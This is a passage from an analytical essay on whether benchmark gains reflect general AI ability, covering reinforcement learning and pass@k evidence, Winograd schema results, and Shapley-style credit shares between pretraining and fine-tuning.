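Task-specific training also weakens some evidence for emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain scale. Some of the ability that small models seemed to lack appeared once they had practiced the task. Older models started to beat guessing on MMLU at around 10²² FLOP of pretraining. After training on 64,000 task examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth of the compute. Scores also rose much more smoothly with compute, and a straight line against the logarithm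 of compute explained 95% of their variation, up from 63%.

These results give some support to both sides of the dispute over AI-complete tasks. Narrow training explains most of the newer models' lead, but once all the models had the same narrow training, their scores still rose with pretraining compute, as supporters of the general reading would expect. Because equal training makes every model a tuned specialist, the method measures how well each base model can do after training for the task, rather than how well it does without that training. The method also needs plenty of suitable task data, and for some tasks the only such data may belong to the developer.

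### Reinforcement learning and the pass@k test

Developers also openly train general models on particular kinds of task. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable problems as standard practice for improving reasoning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, and a program checks the final answer or runs the code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

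GRPO, a common version of this method, judges each attempt against the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

When a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, two right attempts out of eight each get an advantage of about +1.73, and the six wrong ones each get about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model gets no useful signal from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. This training can therefore help only once the model succeeds occasionally.

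That makes it unclear whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones reliable. Researchers investigate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts (its pass@1). The chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds (its pass@256) is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. If tuning raises the success rate to 80%, a user who relies on the first answer will notice a large improvement. But the base model could already produce a correct solution, so tuning may have made an existing ability more reliable without creating a new one.

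The measure can also show losses from tuning. If the base model solves a second problem in 2% of attempts and the tuned model never solves it, tuning has raised the average pass@1 over the two problems from 2% to 40% but lowered the average pass@256 from 99.4% to 50%.

Testers don't know p, so they make more than k attempts and estimate pass@k as the share of all possible groups of k attempts that include at least one right answer. With one success in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

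### Evidence that tuning makes existing abilities reliable

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using models with up to 32 billion weights. The tuned models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and generally overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH.

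| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On new Omni-MATH problems, training nearly tripled the model's single-attempt score, but the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about five points. On MATH500, this share rose slightly before it fell, so training does not necessarily reduce it.

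The tuned models also solved few problems that their base models could not. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its tuned version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the tuned model solved 20, and the model it started from had solved 19 of those.

A model given many attempts may get the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that seemed easy to guess, then read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the problems it solved least often. They found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing is a much smaller concern in programming, where the code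 has to pass a set of tests.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, by contrast, produced a model that outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given. The distilled model had been trained on a stronger model's solutions. Later training can thus extend what a model can do, at least when it brings in solutions from outside the model.

### Evidence that tuning adds something new

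Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 often falls but dispute what follows from it. If one in eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated pass@256 for that problem is already almost exactly 100%, so more training on it cannot raise pass@256 further. The extra training does concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often, and rare solutions to other problems can disappear. Overall pass@256 could therefore fall despite real gains.

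Some problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training. However, the trained model could no longer solve a larger number of other problems. When the model trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. The reinforcement learning method used penalises wrong answers even if every attempt fails, so these problems still affect the weights.

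This is good evidence that falling totals can mislead, but weaker evidence of entirely new abilities. A model with a true success rate of 0.2% on a problem would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Training on groups of failures also never rewards a right answer, which suggests that the base model already gave the new solutions some small probability. The full method of Chen and colleagues raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, or three more problems out of 30. On three other tests it gained at most 0.4 points.

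They also found that the base model scored higher under a more lenient rule about where in a response the answer could appear. They attribute part of the early gain from reinforcement learning to better instruction following and to presenting answers in the form the marking program requires, which amounts to training for the test.

Cai and colleagues obtained larger gains by combining reinforcement learning with teaching. In each of three rounds, a teacher model supplied worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model in training could solve, and reinforcement learning followed. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models seem able to solve more problems than the base models, but reinforcement learning doesn't explain all of the gain, because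 the teacher's solutions introduced some of the reasoning.

Other replies to Yue and colleagues use tasks on which base models are very weak. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) cite the success of ProRL, a prolonged reinforcement learning method, on synthetic reasoning problems of this kind. They argue that the two sides mostly studied different ranges of difficulty, and they built an experiment to test this.

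### Experiments that vary each stage separately

Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on, so Zhang and colleagues trained their own model, with 100 million weights, on artificial word problems. They pretrained it on problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

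On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42%. Reinforcement learning produced new ability in this experiment only when the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do and pretraining had left room for improvement.

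Pretraining also had to cover the basics. Zhang and colleagues varied how often the pretraining data included simple two-operation problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When these problems made up none of the data, or only 0.1%, later reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. A tester who looked only at the reinforcement learning stage would have missed the effect of this small amount of pretraining data.

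Mid-training also helped. For the same total compute, combining mid-training and reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Comparing the finished model only with the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning would hide this contribution, even though mid-training used the same kind of problem.

Shen and colleagues used chess to study the training stages separately. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into a model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

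Shen and colleagues use the term "tail discovery" for cases where an improbable correct move becomes more likely. Much of this would not count as discovery under the pass@k test, because a move with a 4% probability would turn up at least once in 128 tries 99.5% of the time. The same change can therefore be evidence of a new ability by their standard but of an existing one under pass@k.

Experiments that control which methods a model knows also find limits to what reinforcement learning adds. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught three versions of a small Qwen model to solve disguised arithmetic problems. One worked forwards from the start, one worked backwards from the result, and one did either at random. All three reached about 80% on easy problems. After reinforcement learning on harder ones, the versions that knew a single method levelled off at about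 60% and 50%, while the version that knew both learned which method suited which problem and exceeded 95%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods appear.

In programming, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model went from near zero to 60–70% on combinations of skills it had not seen together, but stayed near zero on problems that called for a qualitatively different solution. However, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising skills one at a time may not be enough for tasks that combine them, while practising the combined tasks also helps with the separate skills.

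*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests how to predict which outcome to expect. In experiments with small models in an artificial world, the outcome depended on how many groups of training attempts were likely to include a success with the new behaviour. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 groups of eight attempts. With a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, about 80 groups would contain a success. At 0.001%, the expected number is less than one. By this account, a longer run can lead to discovery where a shorter run of the same method would lead only to reinforcement. The fitted rule did not extend well to new model sizes, so its exact threshold is not reliable elsewhere.

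Studies of models' internals have not settled the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes which outputs a model produces but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were nearly inactive early in training and clearly active by the end. Both could be right, since a model could gain some new features while its representations of arithmetic errors stay the same.

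Yue and colleagues' result therefore seems to hold for problems that pretraining covered well, with training runs of ordinary length and no outside help. Their critics' result holds for problems just beyond the base model's reach, if the model already has the component skills and succeeds often enough to learn. All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and larger models with longer training may succeed often enough to learn on many more problems.

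If training on one kind of problem raises a model's success rate from 0.1% to 80%, the model needed that training to become dependable, whether or not the training created the ability. Classifying the result as narrow or general doesn't require settling that question. A chat model can be general in its range of tasks even when much of its mathematics score comes from specialised training.

### Questions to ask of a general result

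Suppose a chat model scores 90% on a mathematics test, and its developer reports no fine-tuning for that test. Before counting this as a success for general AI, a judge should ask which task data the developer used, including worked solutions, problems for reinforcement learning and any benchmark used in selecting the pretraining text. The training data summaries that the EU requires may help, but they probably won't include every choice the developer made with a benchmark in mind.

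The judge should also ask at which stage the task data entered training. If they were used only in reinforcement learning, the checkpoint from just before that stage provides a fair comparison, and pass@k can show which problems it could already solve. If they were used in mid-training, the judge needs an earlier checkpoint. If they were mixed into pretraining, there is no base model without task-specific training, and the score before fine-tuning already reflects some of it.

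The next step is to check whether a weaker model would match the score after the same task training. If it would, the stronger model's lead came mostly from task training. If the weaker model still falls well short, the remaining gap probably reflects something broader, such as more pretraining. Even a match would not show that broad pretraining was unnecessary, because the weaker model had it too. Only a test of a model trained from scratch on the same task data could show whether pretraining was needed.

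## Classifying the Winograd schema results

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a useful case for these methods because researchers tested several of the same models on it before and after fine-tuning. The best systems scored close to chance in 2016 and about 90% in 2019. Some of the test's designers have since concluded that passing it is poor evidence of common sense, which makes it harder to say who won.

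### Why the sentences seemed to need common sense

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known pair, one sentence says that the trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase "because it is too large", and "it" means the trophy. The other sentence replaces "large" with "small", and "it" means the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge in 2010. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair about a city council that refuses demonstrators a permit.

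Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain the reasoning behind the design in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. A program that always picks the nearest noun will get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%. The rules exclude pairs that a program could solve from the meaning of one word. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy, because pills cannot be pregnant. They also exclude pairs that a program could solve by counting which words occur together, such as one in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it was going so fast". Levesque thought the remaining pairs would require knowledge of the world, such as what stops a thing from fitting into a container.

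Levesque and his colleagues also expected a large collection of English text to help little unless someone had posted the answers online. They were wrong, since the systems that eventually did well had all learned from a great deal of text.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was sceptical from the start. In February 2011 he wrote to Ernest Davis, who composed most of the schemas, that the challenge would produce "a whole host of new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. He liked Winograd's example but considered it one type of problem among thousands. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, suspected that a smart graduate student could find a way to solve the challenge. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built a system that he, Davis and colleagues describe as the first to do much better than chance, and they concede that the sceptics were right.

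### From guessing to 90%

Early systems combined logical rules with knowledge from databases or web searches. One solved 84.2% of the sentences when people analysed the text and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than 50% when software analysed the text. The program could handle the reasoning, but getting the right information into it was hard. At the only competition, held in 2016 with 60 related pronoun questions, the best of six entries scored 58%.

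Pretrained language models offered another source of background knowledge. Ruan and colleagues' BERT-large scored 52.0% on the standard test of 273 sentences before fine-tuning. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) used the same network and most of the same tuning sentences, but reported 61.9% before fine-tuning. The scores probably differ because the two groups posed the question differently. Ruan and colleagues used BERT's next-sentence prediction, while Kocijan's group hid the pronoun and compared how well each candidate filled the gap. Filling gaps was also the larger part of BERT's pretraining.

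Fine-tuning on human-written sentence pairs raised BERT's score to 71.4%. The researchers then generated 2.4 million more training examples from Wikipedia by finding sentences in which a noun appeared twice and hiding its second occurrence. Fine-tuning on the generated sentences alone left the score at 61.9%, and using them before the human-written ones brought it to 72.5%. A smaller experiment may explain why the extra examples helped so little. After tuning on the generated sentences and then on half of the human-written collection, BERT scored 70.3% if that half consisted of complete pairs, but 66.3% if it had only one sentence from each pair. BERT seems to have learned, in part, to respond to the word that differs between the two sentences in a pair.

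The big jump came with a better base model and a much larger tuning set. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write pairs of sentences in the style of the original test. Other workers checked them, which left about 53,000 usable sentences. To remove accidental clues, the researchers tuned a RoBERTa model on 6,000 of these and used it to convert the rest into lists of numbers. They then trained 64 simple classifiers at a time on random samples and discarded sentences that at least three-quarters of the classifiers got right. In one pair they removed, a monkey played with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" or "dull". A classifier can solve it by matching a positive word with the thing the monkey liked.

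The filtered WinoGrande collection has 12,282 sentences, and the researchers released about 31,000 more for training. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande, scored 90.1% on the original Winograd Schema Challenge, where people score 92.1% or 96.5%, depending on the study. On WinoGrande's test questions, the same method scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%.

| Model | Tuning data | Original test, untuned | Original test, tuned |
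|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (Ruan and colleagues) | 1,882 pronoun sentences | 52.0% | 68.1% |
| BERT-large (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues) | About 1,300 sentences from the same collection | 61.9% | 71.4% |
| BERT-large (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues) | The same, after 2.4 million generated sentences | 61.9% | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa-large (Sakaguchi and colleagues) | 1,886 sentences, the whole of that collection | Not reported | 83.1% |
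| RoBERTa-large (Sakaguchi and colleagues) | About 42,000 WinoGrande sentences | Not reported | 90.1% |

RoBERTa is essentially BERT with longer pretraining on more text. When fine-tuned on nearly the same sentences, it scored about 12 points higher than BERT, and the larger tuning set added another 7. Better pretraining therefore contributed more to the improvement over the earlier BERT result than the extra tuning data did, although the 90% result is usually associated with WinoGrande.

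In 2020, GPT-3 came close to these scores without fine-tuning, using at most a few dozen examples in its prompt. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues list it at 88.3% on the original test and 77.7% on WinoGrande, only 1.4 points behind the RoBERTa model trained on tens of thousands of WinoGrande sentences. The score on the original test is less impressive than it looks because GPT-3's training text included test sentences.

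### The argument that fine-tuning did most of the work

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to Square One* that most of the progress on Winograd schemas was not progress in common sense. They attribute it to lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and knowledge that models picked up from large fine-tuning datasets.

Their remedy for lenient scoring is group scoring, in which a model gets a point only if it answers both sentences of a pair correctly:

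group score = min(score on sentence 1, score on sentence 2).

A model that guesses each answer independently gets both right a quarter of the time, so chance falls from 50% to 25%.

The test for leftover clues used sentences with so much text removed that nobody should be able to solve them. One version removed both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and the model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. Another kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The table gives the results for a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on WinoGrande. The WinoGrande scores cover only the 568 development sentences that have a partner.

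| Test | Text shown to the model | Ordinary score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original challenge | Whole sentence | 89.71% | 79.41% |
| Original challenge | Candidates removed | 60.72% | 40.35% |
| Original challenge | Only the part with the pronoun | 64.88% | 33.88% |
| WinoGrande | Whole sentence | 71.49% | 58.45% |
| WinoGrande | Candidates removed | 53.07% | 31.05% |
| WinoGrande | Only the part with the pronoun | 53.11% | 22.34% |

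The original challenge contains clues that have nothing to do with common sense. Other researchers had already marked 37 of its sentences as solvable by word association. Even with those sentences excluded and the candidates removed from the rest, RoBERTa got 34.41% of pairs right. It also solved the trophy pair in both damaged versions. Elazar and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had memorised the pair, because they found the sentence on several websites, two of which were in a web collection that RoBERTa's developers reported using. They trust WinoGrande more because it has fewer clues.

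Even so, the clues explain only part of the score. RoBERTa's group score on the original challenge was almost twice as high with the whole sentence as with the candidates removed.

The most important experiment for the dispute tested models before fine-tuning. Elazar and colleagues avoided comparing candidates directly because BERT-like models split some names into more pieces than others, which makes the comparison unfair. Instead, they replaced the pronoun with the right answer and hid the special word. The model had to choose "large" or "small" to complete "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ___", and then do the same for a version ending "because the suitcase is too ___".

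| Untuned model | Original, ordinary | Original, group | WinoGrande, ordinary | WinoGrande, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 61.41% | 23.91% | 55.56% | 12.50% |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.91% | 47.83% | 54.86% | 12.50% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 78.80% | 57.61% | 58.68% | 20.83% |

Every model's group score on WinoGrande was below 25%. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models performed no better than chance once scoring and clues were accounted for, and that their later gains came from the labelled examples used in fine-tuning.

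They doubt that this is a good way to acquire common sense, because there are far too many everyday facts to put in a tuning set. In one WinoGrande training sentence, a steel property is harder than a wooden one. A model could learn from it that steel is hard, and then solve a test sentence about a ball crashing through a table "because it was made of steel", without learning anything about styrofoam.

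Finally, they measured how scores rise with the amount of tuning data. These are the WinoGrande group scores, averaged over three runs:

| Tuning sentences | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.67% | 16.61% | 17.23% |
| 100 | 11.71% | 10.22% | 19.89% |
| 500 | 12.42% | 14.17% | 32.35% |
| 2,000 | 22.32% | 16.35% | 53.27% |
| 10,000 | 31.85% | 52.27% | 59.98% |
| 16,000 | 39.31% | 53.14% | 64.21% |

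After the initial rise, thousands more sentences bring small improvements. Sakaguchi and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary scoring and estimated that RoBERTa would need more than 118,000 examples to match people on WinoGrande, far more than any person needs.

### Problems with the argument

Even on these numbers, it is too strong to conclude that pretraining provided nothing useful. Untuned RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge scored well above chance on the original challenge, including under group scoring. Elazar and colleagues give this result less weight because of the clues in that test. But when they excluded the 37 sentences known to be solvable by association, the two models still got 42.47% and 54.79% of pairs right.

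The WinoGrande scores are also less random than they look. A group score below 25% does not mean that a model knows less than a guesser. If it prefers the word "large" and gives that answer to both sentences, it gets exactly one right, which counts as 50% under ordinary scoring and zero under group scoring. The two published scores are enough to work out how often this happened, because

ordinary score = pairs with both right + ½ × pairs with one right.

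Untuned RoBERTa-large's 54.86% accuracy on WinoGrande equals the 12.50% of pairs in which it got both sentences right plus half of the 84.72% in which it chose the same word for both. It got both wrong in the remaining 2.8%. When it changed its answer, it was right about four times out of five, compared with half the time for a guesser. The percentages fit 144 pairs, which makes this 18 pairs right and 4 wrong, although Elazar and colleagues give a larger number of converted sentences, 354, in their text. ALBERT-xxlarge changed its answer in 24% of pairs and was right in 86% of those. On the original challenge, the same arithmetic implies that neither model ever got both sentences of a pair wrong.

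So the untuned models seem to have had some relevant knowledge, but a strong preference for one of the two words usually hid it. Fine-tuning may have helped largely by weakening that preference. The tuned RoBERTa-large changed its answer in about 74% of WinoGrande pairs and was right in 79% of those, about the same rate as before tuning. The comparison is loose because the untuned model probably changed its answer only on the easiest pairs, and the tuned model was choosing between nouns. Still, it fits Kocijan's finding that complete pairs make better tuning data.

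To check whether the altered format had lowered the untuned scores, Elazar and colleagues tuned RoBERTa-large on the same sentences in both formats. The group score was 55.93% in the original format and 64.97% in the altered one, so the altered format was, if anything, easier. This is good evidence about tuned models, but an untuned model has not been trained out of its bias toward common words, so the altered format could still have lowered its score.

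ALBERT's learning curve suggests that the tuning set taught the model how to use what it already knew, rather than supplying the knowledge. Its group score rose from about 20% with 100 sentences to 53% with 2,000, and another 14,000 sentences added only 11 points. Two thousand sentences about assorted everyday situations can't contain most of the facts needed for the test questions. Elazar and colleagues themselves suggest that some knowledge may be present after pretraining and that tuning then teaches the reasoning. Ruan and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. With a version of BERT-large that also used the grammatical structure of each sentence, a fifth of the tuning set (about 376 sentences) produced half of the total gain.

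In the learning-curve table, BERT-large got 39% of pairs right, RoBERTa-large 53% and ALBERT-xxlarge 64% after tuning on the same 16,000 sentences. The tuning data therefore cannot explain the differences. ALBERT has a different design from the other two, but BERT and RoBERTa are nearly the same network and differ mainly in their pretraining.

*Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) complicates the argument on both sides by showing that scores depend partly on how the task is set up. The study used the version of the challenge in SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, on which the best score had risen from 64% to 89% when RoBERTa appeared. The earlier system used BERT to judge, yes or no, whether a pronoun referred to one marked noun. RoBERTa's developers had it compare all the candidates and reused the output layer that had learned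 to fill gaps during pretraining. Switching to the newer format raised validation accuracy by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 points for BERT, with no change to the pretrained model. Scores also varied widely with the training settings and random seed. Across 60 runs per format, some did no better than guessing while others matched the best published results.

Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from a better task format. This weakens the claim that RoBERTa had acquired much more common sense than BERT, though RoBERTa still did better when both used the same format. It also weakens the claim that fine-tuning supplied the ability, because part of the benefit came from reusing a pretrained layer instead of training a new one. RoBERTa's results also varied less when it reused that layer.

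Kocijan, Davis and colleagues largely accept Elazar and colleagues' critique. They agree that a fine-tuned model's success doesn't reliably measure how much common sense it has learned, since it may be able to use its knowledge of sizes and containers only to resolve pronouns. They caution, however, that the analysis concentrated on models trained with labelled examples and doesn't address the later successes of models trained without them. Elazar and colleagues did test untuned models, as the WinoGrande results above show, but those were much smaller than GPT-3 and much worse at this task. GPT-3 scored 77.7% on WinoGrande without fine-tuning, so its score is difficult to attribute to supervision.

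### Working out the credit shares

The Shapley rule gives pretraining the average of what it adds alone and what it adds on top of fine-tuning. Applying it requires a score for the same network tuned from scratch. Suppose for now that such a network stays at chance, c, as an untrained one does. Then

pretraining's credit = ½ [(P − c) + (B − c)],

where P is the untuned score and B is the tuned one. The share is this credit divided by the whole gain, B − c. For Ruan and colleagues,

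½ [(52.0 − 50) + (68.1 − 50)] = ½ (2.0 + 18.1) = 10.05 points,

which is 56% of the 18.1-point gain. For Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues,

½ [(61.9 − 50) + (71.4 − 50)] = ½ (11.9 + 21.4) = 16.65 points,

or 78% of 21.4. Both groups used BERT-large, and most of the difference comes from the two ways of questioning the untuned model.

The remaining rows use the RoBERTa-large scores from Elazar and colleagues.

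| Model and test | Chance (c) | Untuned (P) | Tuned (B) | Pretraining's credit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, original (Ruan and colleagues) | 50 | 52.0 | 68.1 | 10.05 | 56% |
| BERT-large, original (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues) | 50 | 61.9 | 71.4 | 16.65 | 78% |
| RoBERTa-large, original, ordinary scoring | 50 | 73.91 | 89.71 | 31.81 | 80% |
| RoBERTa-large, original, group scoring | 25 | 47.83 | 79.41 | 38.62 | 71% |
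| RoBERTa-large, WinoGrande, ordinary scoring | 50 | 54.86 | 71.49 | 13.18 | 61% |
| RoBERTa-large, WinoGrande, group scoring | 25 | 12.50 | 58.45 | 10.48 | 31% |

The RoBERTa shares are approximate because the untuned and tuned scores come from different questions. The untuned models were tested only on sentences that could be converted to the altered format, and they chose between special words, whereas the tuned model chose between nouns.

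A supporter of the narrow reading would naturally quote the 31%. In that row, however, pretraining alone counts as a loss of 12.5 points, as if it had made the network worse at the task than random weights. The loss comes from assuming that an untrained network guesses each answer independently. A network with random weights is more likely to favour one answer and give it to both sentences, because the two inputs are almost identical. Its group score would then be close to zero. With c = 0, pretraining's share on WinoGrande becomes

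½ (12.50 + 58.45) ÷ 58.45 = 61%,

the same as under ordinary scoring. The share on the original challenge likewise goes back to 80%.

The higher shares also depend on an assumption, which is that tuning from scratch achieves nothing. Under that assumption, the calculation gives pretraining at least half the credit whenever the untuned model scores at or above chance. Ruan's 56% is therefore close to the lowest value the calculation could have given, and it doesn't show that pretraining contributed slightly more than half.

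The closest thing to a measured score for training from scratch is 56%, which Juri Opitz and Anette Frank achieved in 2018 with a neural network trained on the same collection of pronoun sentences. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues list it among systems that did not use a pretrained language model. The comparison is imperfect because the network was not BERT and used InferSent, a previously trained tool for representing sentences. The score is also not far above chance. On a test of 273 sentences, the best of ten random guessers would exceed 55% more than a third of the time. Using 56% as the from-scratch score lowers pretraining's share to 39% on Ruan's numbers and 64% on Kocijan's.

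Two results suggest that the true value is nearer to 50%. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that BERT and RoBERTa stayed at chance on WinoGrande when fine-tuned on only the 9,248 filtered training sentences, and a network with no pretraining would be unlikely to do better on the same sentences. RoBERTa-base also barely beat guessing on SWAG when trained from scratch. Neither result shows what a network could learn from all 40,938 WinoGrande training sentences, which contain more of the clues that the filter was meant to remove.

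The evidence that these scores depended on pretraining is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much they depended on it. The scores improved when developers changed only the pretrained model, and GPT-3 did nearly as well without fine-tuning.

### Paraphrased sentences and reasons

WinoGrande scores kept rising after 2020. A specialist based on T5, tuned on WinoGrande and other common-sense tests, reached 91.3% in 2021. GPT-4, a general model, scored 87.5% in 2023 with a few examples in its prompt, well ahead of the tuned RoBERTa of 2019 but behind the best specialist.

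*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scores hold up when the sentences are reworded. It rewrote the 1,267 WinoGrande development sentences so that the blank came at the end. The trophy sentence might become "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase, and the thing that is too large is the ___". It dropped 82 sentences that were ungrammatical or otherwise unsuitable. Every untuned model it tested did worse on the new versions.

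| Untuned model | WinoGrande | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 72% | 62% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 74% | 68% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 66% | 56% |
| OPT, 66 billion | 69% | 58% |

Memorisation does not seem to explain the drop on the development sentences. Gevers and colleagues found none of these sentences in the training text of the Pythia models and only 22 in that of the first Llama models, yet those models also did worse on the paraphrases. Memorisation may play a part in the drop on the original challenge, whose sentences are all over the web. On a sample of 100 of them, the largest Llama 2 model fell from 88% to 66%.

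Part of the drop may be due to a change in scoring. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues filled the blank with each candidate and compared the probabilities of the words that followed. The paraphrases end at the blank, so Gevers and colleagues had to compare the probabilities of the candidates themselves. *WinoWhy* (Zhang, Zhao and Song, 2020) had reported that GPT-2 does better with the first method, probably because it depends less on how common each candidate word is. Gevers and colleagues think their new scoring is the fairer test of whether a model has worked out the reference. But because the wording and the scoring changed together, we can't attribute all of the 8 points that Llama 2 lost to fragile understanding.

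Llama 2's scores on the paraphrased schemas also rose with model size, from 58% to 70%, and none of that improvement came from tuning for the task. Pythia's stayed at about 52% at every size. All of these models are far behind the general models of 2026, so the size of the drop is poor evidence of how current models would do.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could recognise the reason for an answer. In "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry", the pronoun means the fish because hungry things tend to eat. A bad reason might be true but irrelevant, such as that the worm is being eaten. The researchers collected 1,270 good reasons and 1,595 bad ones for the original challenge. Models that scored about 90% on the pronouns struggled to tell the good reasons from the bad. Fine-tuning on the reasons helped, but the results were sensitive to how the data were distributed. The test is a little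 harsh, since a person can understand a sentence and still be bad at judging explanations. Still, we would expect this result if much of the 90% came from skill at one type of question.

### The classification

The tuned RoBERTa and GPT-3 reached similar scores by different routes, so they are the most informative pair to classify.

| Object and criterion | RoBERTa tuned on WinoGrande | GPT-3 with a prompt |
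|---|---|---|
| Finished weights: range of tasks done well | Narrow, with some transfer to similar tests | Much broader, though uneven |
| Base model: adaptability to many tasks | General | General |
| Training recipe: efficiency in learning the skill | Low, since even 40,938 examples left it 15 points behind people on WinoGrande | High if only the prompt counts as experience, very low if the pretraining text does |
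| Deployed product: parity with a well-educated adult | No | No |
| Achievement: what went into it | Broad text and about 42,000 task examples | Broad text, including some of the test sentences |

The first row needs a qualification. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) concludes that the successful systems had not demonstrated common sense or an ability to do other language tasks. But Sakaguchi and colleagues also tested their tuned RoBERTa on COPA, where the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. It scored 84.4% with no training on COPA, close to the 86.4% that RoBERTa scored after tuning on COPA. This shows only modest breadth, since COPA is also a two-choice test of common sense, but the tuning had not confined the model to resolving pronouns.

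The implications for the label "AI-complete" depend on which task it described. If the task was to score about as well as people on Levesque's sentences, the prediction that only a generally intelligent system could do so was wrong, because RoBERTa came close in 2019 without being generally intelligent. The narrow reading is right about that, but it is wrong if it also implies that training on pronouns was enough, since broad pretraining appears to have been essential.

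If the task was common sense itself, the 2019 result is not evidence for either side, because the test did not measure common sense well enough. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues take this view, and the damaged sentences that RoBERTa could still solve strongly support it. They also judged more broadly in 2022 that AI systems lacked reliable common sense, but GPT-3 was still a leading example then, so applying that judgement to current models would require new evidence.

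## Classifying the machine translation results

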